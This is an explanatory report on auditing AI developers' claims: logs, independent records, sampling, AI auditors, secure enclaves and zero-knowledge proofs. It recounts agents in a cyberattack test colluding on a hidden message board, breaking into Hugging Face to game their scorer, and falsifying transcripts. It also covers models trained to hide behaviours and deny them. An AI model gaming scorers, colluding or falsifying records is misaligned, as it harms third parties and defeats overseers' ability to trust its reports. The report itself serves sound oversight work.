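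Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, as released. It accepts one command at a time, so when the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single command. It logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the log was missing commands the model had issued, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a badly formed command. The logs still looked orderly and complete. In a cyberattack test, a missing command might have been the model's best idea for breaking in. Whole activities can also go unobserved. In October 2026, outside reviewers found that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs.

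*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and it records three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every such email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost it, or an employee may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to tell which, but she now knows she cannot rely on the agent's log alone.

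Zhao and his co-authors also prove that a log written only by the audited party can never establish a claim about *every* action. For example, a log in which every email has an approval could come from a month in which the agent sent only those emails, or from one in which it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. No analysis of the log can distinguish the two cases, however good the signatures are. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one authenticated email that has no approval in a complete record of approvals.

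The example claim has the same asymmetry. If the developer's log contains a successful break-in that the public statement left out, the auditor can conclude that the description was false, but if she finds none, she can conclude only that the developer did not record one.

### A second record

Close reading is an unreliable way to detect changes to a log. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to say which logs had been changed. One model caught 85 per cent of the alterations but also flagged 42 per cent of the untouched logs. The model that best distinguished altered logs from untouched ones caught about half of the alterations, and a human panel caught 37 per cent.

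They did much better with a second log that the harness could not write to. It recorded activity at the two points a harness cannot avoid, capturing every message between the harness and the model and every program started or file changed on the computer. A simple comparison of the two logs showed what the harness had left out or added. In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules of comparison before any of the 84 runs. The method found 64 of 66 alterations. On the untouched logs, it flagged only commands that SWE-agent really had dropped. However, none of the runs lasted more than seven minutes, and tests of frontier models can run far longer.

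A second log can also record a false result. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received it. The false result then passed through the message traffic into the second log. But the log of programs also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An independent sensor should therefore sit as close as possible to the event it records. In a cyberattack test, the best place is the practice network. If an outside evaluator runs that network on its own machines, those machines will record a break-in regardless of what the developer's software logs.

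Whoever runs the second log could falsify it. To address this, Dai and colleagues compared their records of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with the model provider's own copies, and every one matched exactly. A frontier developer testing its own model on its own computers has no such outsider, since it wrote the harness, operates the machines and provides the model. It would have to let an outsider keep a record. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen frameworks for building AI agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

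Auditors can also repeat part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses data centres that keep a register of what their chips do, so that a verifier can rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. A published Merkle root stops the developer from correcting its entries after learning which ones the auditor has picked. If 2 per cent of the entries in the million-record log are false, and repeating an entry exposes a false one, an auditor who repeats 200 at random has about a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one entry is false, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch widespread fabrication but unlikely to find a single break-in that somebody relabelled as a failure. The auditor also cannot sample an attempt that was never logged.

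### Why investigators believe flight recorders

Bindschaedler and colleagues named their system after the flight recorder, but they state that it guarantees only the integrity of the data it receives, not its completeness. Aviation investigators, by contrast, trusted flight recorders long before anyone thought of hashing their contents, mainly because of where the data comes from and who gets to examine it.

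An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a data recorder that stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude and heading. Both record automatically. The data recorder stores the positions of the pilots' controls separately from those of the rudder and other moving surfaces, so investigators can compare what the crew commanded with what the aircraft did. Regulators decide what the recorders must capture, so the airline cannot drop a measurement to avoid embarrassment.

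After a crash, a government agency takes charge of the recorders. Under international rules (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention), the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, which aims to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates separately from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too. Investigators compare the recorders with radar tracks, air traffic control tapes and the wreckage. An airline that tampered with a recorder would have to make its account consistent with all of that evidence.

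Flight recorders still fail, mostly because they are incomplete. In 1997, both recorders on SilkAir Flight 185 stopped before the aircraft dived into a river in Indonesia, killing everyone on board. American investigators thought one of the pilots had probably disconnected the voice recorder and crashed on purpose, while Indonesia's investigators said they could not determine the cause. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet, which landed safely. Its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the part investigators wanted. Later that year, the US Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

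AI developers could do better than airlines in some respects. They can store every prompt, reply and command word for word, copy the log to another country within seconds, and rerun a doubtful attempt, which is impossible with a crash. But they mostly lack independent sensors and a required list of things to record. They also control access. Outside assessors who see non-public information typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, as Brundage and colleagues report, whereas a crash investigator does not need the airline's permission.

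A plane crash is also obvious, so people know to investigate. A developer can skip half of a cyberattack test without leaving any visible sign, so outsiders may have no reason to ask for the log. Investigators of AI incidents will also face a problem that aviation does not have, because an AI agent that can write to its own log might falsify it. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face involved falsified transcripts.

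### What the law requires

The best-known logging rule is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. After a postponement, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

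Article 12 would also do little to help verify part 1 of the example claim, because it covers high-risk systems in use rather than a frontier developer's tests before release. More relevant parts of the Act require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial testing, and track and report serious incidents. In California, a developer that blacks out part of a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years. These laws make it more likely that some account of a test will exist when an investigator asks for it. But a developer can satisfy them with documents it wrote itself, and the laws don't require a tamper-evident log or a second record held by someone else.

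Technical standards may eventually go further. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, would require audit records for AI agents to be tamper-evident. Zhao notes that the draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. It would also allow the agent's operator to be the only one writing the log.

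## Reading the records at scale

An auditor who receives a complete, tamper-evident log of the developer's cyberattack test may still be unable to read it all. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read even 100 million tokens. The auditor therefore has to read a sample or use software to read the log, and either way she needs to know how much she is likely to miss.

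### How many records to check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem. Its inspectors cannot measure every item in a large store, so the agency uses a formula to decide how many to pick at random.

Let *N* be the number of records, *d* the number of bad ones and *n* the number the auditor checks. Each bad record has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in her sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. If the bad records escape independently of one another, the chance that all *d* escape is (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. The auditor sets this equal to *β*, the chance of missing them all that she is willing to accept, and solves for *n*:

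(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* = *β*

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

The escapes are not quite independent, but treating them as independent introduces only a tiny error. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that in every case relevant to nuclear inspection, the exact sample size is the same as the approximate one or at most three items smaller.

An auditor has a log of a million records and wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record, so *β* is 0.05. She needs to check about 300 records if 10,000 are bad, about 29,500 if 100 are bad, and 950,000 if only one is bad.

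These figures assume that she recognises every bad record she reads. The IAEA's definition of detection covers both selecting a bad item and identifying it. If she recognises only a share *s* of the bad records she reads, the chance of catching each one falls to *s* × *n*/*N*, and she has to divide the sample size by *s* to compensate. If she recognises half of them, she needs about 59,000 checks in the middle case.

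| Bad records in a log of 1,000,000 | Checks needed if she recognises all of them | Checks needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 59,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | Not achievable |

In the bottom row, a checker who reads the whole log still has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the bad record. Dividing by *s* works only if she misses bad records at random. If she never recognises a certain kind of falsification, *s* is zero for that kind, and reading more records will not help.

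Sampling works well for nuclear material because physics sets a minimum for *d*. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each holding about 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for this kind of uranium is 75 kilograms, roughly the amount that could make one bomb after further processing. To steal that much, someone would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies, so an inspector who measures five has a 50 per cent chance of catching the theft. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into a weapon, the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

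The minimum number of records a developer must falsify in an AI log to support a false claim depends on the claim. Suppose the developer says that its model succeeded in 20 per cent of 10,000 attempts, when the true figure is 25 per cent. It must have relabelled at least 500 successes as failures, and an auditor who rechecks 60 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer says that the model never succeeded, it may have relabelled only one attempt, and the auditor would have to recheck 9,500 for the same chance of finding it. Auditors can therefore check an average with a small sample, but to confirm that something never happened they have to read almost every record. Claims about dangerous abilities are often of the second kind, because one genuine break-in is enough to show that a model can break in.

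Auditors can make useful claims from small samples if they keep the claims modest. Mohl and colleagues wanted to rule out serious flaws, such as an answer key that the model could read, in more than 5 per cent of a benchmark's transcripts. They calculated that a person who recognises 80 per cent of flaws would have to read about 75 transcripts and find nothing wrong. AI software that recognises half would need to read about 120. A benchmark that passed could still have flaws in 2 per cent of its transcripts.

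### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the best public account of how outsiders investigated such an event.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also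 wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts of their reasoning and actions, which gave them a reason to falsify records that investigators would later need.

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 of free credits for running its models.

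OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its own investigation was done well, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI has its models under control would also need answers to the excluded questions.

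The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read them instead, and by the last visit OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the same amount of text would take under seven minutes.

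The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that seemed to show the behaviour, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The investigators read some excerpts and messages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators mostly had to rely on the agents' findings.

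The investigators' check for missing transcripts is worth copying. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then ran a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators wrote in their draft, as a limitation, that they had studied a minority of the events, selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for use of the message board.

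The investigators repeated the check with the larger set. An AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to agents in the set. The investigators concluded that these agents had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent of the activity, because some had gaps or ended early. The sample alone cannot support a figure much above 95 per cent for the messages, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with nearly 5 per cent coming from agents outside the set. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the comparison is better evidence against accidental omission than against deliberate omission.

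Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least 96 of them. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no sign that an agent had managed to change its transcript after the fact. But an earlier AI search for deception had missed the falsified entries. The investigators discovered them while following up its results, and added a dedicated search on their last visit. That search missed several others, including some by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications designed to be harder to find.

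The investigators called the AI agents that did the analysis "often-unreliable". One agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and nobody noticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and doubted that they would have noticed.

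These limits affect some findings much more than others. If an agent's transcript shows it attacking Hugging Face and the company's own records agree, the reliability of the software that found the passage hardly matters. The negative findings are weaker. The investigators reported that agents very rarely considered alerting a human, and they found only weak signs that agents tried to hide from people. Both conclusions depend on how much GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked, which nobody measured. The details of the agents' motives are also uncertain, because AI agents labelled 97 out of 100 attackers as interested in the scorer and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

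### How reliable are AI auditors?

METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents. The main argument for AI auditors is that a mediocre reader who covers all the records can be more useful than an excellent one who covers a thousandth of them, especially when the auditor is looking for something rare.

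There is some evidence that this works. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents for four kinds of flaw in the test itself. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading at random would probably have missed. They also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied a lot across benchmarks and types of flaw.

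AI auditors do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. *SWE-Misbehavior* (2026) tested them on programming agents and compared their judgments with labels from three people on each of 200 samples. The AI judges agreed strongly with people on specific matters, such as whether the agent had read a file or used too many resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out what the actions meant together. An auditor checking the example claim can expect a similar difference. She can probably rely on software to check whether the model ever ran a particular command, but she should be more cautious about using it to judge whether the model was really trying.

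Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Newer models may do much better, but poor logs would still limit them. The same survey describes an attempt to check existing agent logs against safety rules. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The Hugging Face investigators' transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from clues such as an agent checking the date.

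An auditor can plant faults to measure how much her software misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and to deny them when asked. They then gave an AI investigator ten guesses to identify each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it questioned models rather than reading logs, so these percentages do not apply to log auditing, but the method does. If an auditor secretly adds 50 false records to a log and her software finds 25, she can use 0.5 as her estimate of *s* in the sampling formula.

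The estimate will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. A dishonest developer would try to make its falsifications unlike any planted fault. Mohl and colleagues used artificial flaws to develop their scanners because real ones were scarce, but excluded the artificial flaws when they measured how well the scanners worked.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

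An obvious remedy for an unreliable checker is to add another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this helps. Suppose two AI checkers accept a false claim with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. The chance *F* that both accept the same false claim is

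*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims, another accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, only 0.5 per cent of false claims will get past both. If the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one does, 5 per cent will get past both, and the weaker checker adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, 2.1 per cent will get past both. That is better than using the better checker alone, but about four times the rate an auditor would expect if she assumed independence.

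Using models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, here by reading their internal activity instead of their answers. When they paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Each checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its independence, so an auditor may do better to choose an accurate second checker than one that is merely different. These models were judging short factual statements, and nobody knows whether the same figures hold for frontier models reading long logs.

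Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident mistakes, even at high effort. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

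However, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that extra checkers helped a great deal. Five models looked for known flaws in a set of biology tasks. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 46 per cent of the flaws alone, and all five together found 83 per cent. The two results are compatible because this study counted a flaw as found if *any* model reported it, whereas Gorbett and colleagues studied what it means when models *agree* that nothing is wrong. An auditor should therefore treat a warning from any checker as a reason to look, and put much less weight on unanimous approval. This approach produces more false alarms, and somebody has to review the lists of suspected flaws. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone reported 114.

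Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require the auditor to know the correct answers. The auditor asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance whether an agent's command succeeded and, separately, whether it failed. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they share an error. The check cannot catch models that are consistently wrong. A model that wrongly accepts "the break-in failed" and rejects "the break-in succeeded" passes the check, just as a model that read the log correctly would.

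Models may also judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier work than when it was unlabelled. This is a reason not to use a model to audit itself, although the Hugging Face investigators had to do so in part. A competitor's model would not be rating its own work, but a developer might be reluctant to send confidential logs to a competitor.

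*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, proposes a sensible division of labour. Ordinary software collects the evidence in records that the AI auditor cannot change. The AI auditor sorts the evidence and drafts findings, and a person reads the cited records, not just the AI's summary, before approving the findings. This protects well against invented findings, because the person can see that the cited records do not support them. It does little to catch problems the AI auditor overlooked, because no finding directs the person to the relevant records. To catch those, the person would also have to read a random sample of the records that the AI auditor passed as harmless.

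### How long a finding stays true

If an auditor establishes that the developer ran its cyberattack test on 3 March as described (part 1 of the example claim), that finding will always be true. But findings about which model is in service (part 2), or whether its safeguards work, can become false the next day.

An accurate audit can go out of date within days, as OpenAI's fixes in July 2026 show. OpenAI's technical report says that on 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. It took the service offline, closed the routes to the internet that it knew about over the next day, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet, so an auditor who inspected the repairs on 6 July could have written an accurate report that was out of date two days later.

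The METR investigation was fast for an outside audit, but it came out 44 days after the last events it covered. OpenAI had already stopped using the main model involved on 25 July. The findings were still valuable evidence of what AI agents can do, but weaker evidence about the systems OpenAI was running when the report came out. Suppose a developer makes changes at random times, on average once every 30 days, and each change could overturn an audit finding. The chance of no such change in 44 days is *e*^(−44/30), or about 23 per cent. The chance is about 2 per cent over sixteen weeks, which is how long METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report took to appear.

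Besides dating her report, the auditor should list the conditions under which she tested the system, including the model's fingerprint, the tools it could use and the settings of its filters. The finding would then lapse when any of these changed, and the developer would have to tell her about the change. Small changes would not always require a new audit, but someone other than the developer should decide which ones are small.

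Continuous monitoring can shorten the delay, since software can read each record as it arrives. It still needs people who understand the warnings and have the authority to act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using the internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The alert on 5 July led to the repairs, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered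 an earlier response.

False alarms make such mistakes more likely. If a monitor reads a million records a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive a thousand false alarms daily. They will soon start looking for reasons to dismiss alarms, and an odd but apparently harmless message board is easy to dismiss. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer alarms, but it would also catch a smaller share of real attacks.

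If the developer runs the monitor, outsiders also have to rely on the developer's account of what it found. The IAEA's "near real time systems" offer a partial answer. Software compares the events that a nuclear plant declares with those that the agency's own equipment detects. When the two match, the software can notify the plant that it may take its next step, which is often hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. AI developers could follow a similar rule before publishing a model's weights, which they cannot take back once people have downloaded them. They would have to wait until an outsider's records of the safety tests matched their own, and until the fingerprint of the model they were about to publish matched that of the model tested.

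## Proving facts about a computation without revealing it

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the hash of the safety-tested model. Most frontier developers keep their weights secret and send users only the model's replies, so they could publish the hash of the tested model and then answer users with a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users cannot reliably detect such a switch from the replies alone, even when the replies are good. To check part 2 of the example claim, that the model in service is the one that was tested, an outsider therefore needs evidence about a computation that runs on the developer's machines and uses a file she is not allowed to see.

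Secure hardware can sign a statement about the software running on it, and a zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a reply came from particular weights without revealing them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), both aim to certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as already feasible and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want such proofs, because they would expose an employee or hacker who had tampered with the model.

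### Secure hardware

Many processors can set aside an enclave (or trusted execution environment), an area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip also contains a secret key that software cannot extract. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with this key, producing an attestation. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of a program she has inspected.

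Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to settle a standoff. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over her test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. In their design, both files go into the enclave and neither side sees the other's:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
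2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip attests to the software and the public key, so everyone knows that only this software holds the private key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the test in a walled-off area, so that malicious code in either file cannot interfere with the rest. It produces a single overall result.
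5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The enclave posts the statement to a public log.
6. A second enclave later answers users. It fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

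The last step verifies part 2, since a user can confirm that every reply came from a model with a known test result. Schnabl and his co-authors set six goals for the design. Outsiders should be able to verify the model, the test and each reply. The weights and questions should stay confidential. Anyone should be able to rebuild and inspect the enclave's software, and the enclave should keep nothing from one session to the next. They assume an attacker may control the network, copy the machine's memory or restore it to an earlier state. They do not try to stop an attacker from taking the service offline, and they assume the hardware manufacturer is honest.

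The prototype was slow. It ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at 1.84 tokens per second in an Amazon enclave. The uncompressed model ran at 202 tokens per second on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. A test that used 100 million tokens would take the prototype over a year and a half. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches the cost of an ordinary processor *without* an enclave.)

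Most of that overhead comes from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave adds only about a factor of two. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with a secure mode could reduce the total overhead to about five times, though in 2025 they noted that this mode could not yet spread a model over several GPUs, as large models require. Developers are building similar systems anyway to protect their customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can decrypt data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

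A server's owner can still attack an enclave physically. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack they called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 worth of parts, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted Intel's attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign attestations for software that never ran in an enclave. Chip makers generally say that their products do not protect against such attacks.

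Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a bank that rents servers and worries about remote hackers. In an audit, however, the company under suspicion may have physical access to the servers. An auditor who relies on attestation should ask who controls that access and, preferably, have someone other than the developer guard the servers. She could also run the test on several manufacturers' chips and accept whichever attestation she trusts. Schnabl et al. suggest this but warn that it makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

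Attestation also covers only the software inside the enclave. Miller describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then cut off three of them, apparently including one that uses only secure hardware. The chips may still have worked, since prompts can also leak from a reseller's computers before they reach the enclave, or through a flaw in software whose hash matches.

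### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require the user to trust the developer's hardware at all. The developer first publishes a commitment *c*, a short fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights *W*. Then, for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, it proves this statement:

*There are weights W such that commit(W) = c and running the model with W on x gives y.*

The developer is the prover and the user is the verifier. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Even a prover that cheats has only a negligible chance of convincing her of a false one, a property called soundness. The proof is "zero-knowledge" because she learns nothing about *W* beyond the truth of the statement.

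It may seem odd that she can check the calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check such products in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that *A* × *B* = *D*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Dr*.

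Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. With *r* = (1, 1), she gets (41, 93) and (41, 94), so she catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), she would miss it. Proof systems make this unlikely by drawing the entries of *r* from a huge range. If they keep only remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong product has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

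Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea. The weights have to stay secret, so the prover commits to them and reveals only a few disguised values at random points. It must commit before it knows the points, or it could put its errors elsewhere. In a live exchange, the verifier would choose the points after the prover commits. Without one, the prover can compute the points by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so that changing its answer also changes the points.

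*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to link a model's test score to the service its users receive. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further messages from the prover.) The developer proves that the weights committed to in *c* achieved a certain score. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the same weights. The demonstration included only small language models because the proofs required so much computation.

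These proofs have since become much faster to produce. In 2024, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters could take up to fifteen minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of these for any one token, and the computation needed for a proof depends on that smaller number (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

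*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives further performance figures. The developer takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. But each proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing the reply.

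Proving every reply would take too much computation, but random checks would be practical. Proving one reply in a thousand would increase the developer's GPU time by only 7 to 9 per cent. Suppose the developer secretly answered 1 per cent of requests with a different model. If users collectively demanded proofs of 300 random replies, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one came from the wrong model, and the developer could not prove that one. For these checks to work, the developer would have to sign every reply when sending it, before knowing which ones users would challenge, and a failure to produce a proof would have to count against it.

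Length is a more serious obstacle. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or about 770 words, while an AI agent attacking a computer network may produce millions. A dishonest developer could use the tested model for short requests, which users can challenge, and another model for long ones. Until proofs cover long sessions, they provide little protection where the ability to carry out cyberattacks matters most.

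A simpler kind of check might become practical before full proofs do. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate steps of a calculation in a Merkle tree and then reveals the steps along a few random paths. This takes far less time than a full proof but, like any spot check, may miss a small alteration.

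### Training data and training runs

Developers could in principle prove facts about training in the same way. They could prove that a particular training program, run on a committed set of data, produced the weights behind *c*. They could also prove that every document in that set had passed a filter that screens out, say, instructions for writing malware, without showing anyone the documents. The proof would establish that the filter ran, but outsiders would still have to judge whether it was any good.

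Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a reply. Training involves far more computation, spread over thousands of chips, and small rounding differences can give two correct runs of the same procedure slightly different weights. If training proofs had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a $100 million training run would cost more than $7 billion. So far, zero-knowledge systems have mostly proved replies and small adjustments to existing models.

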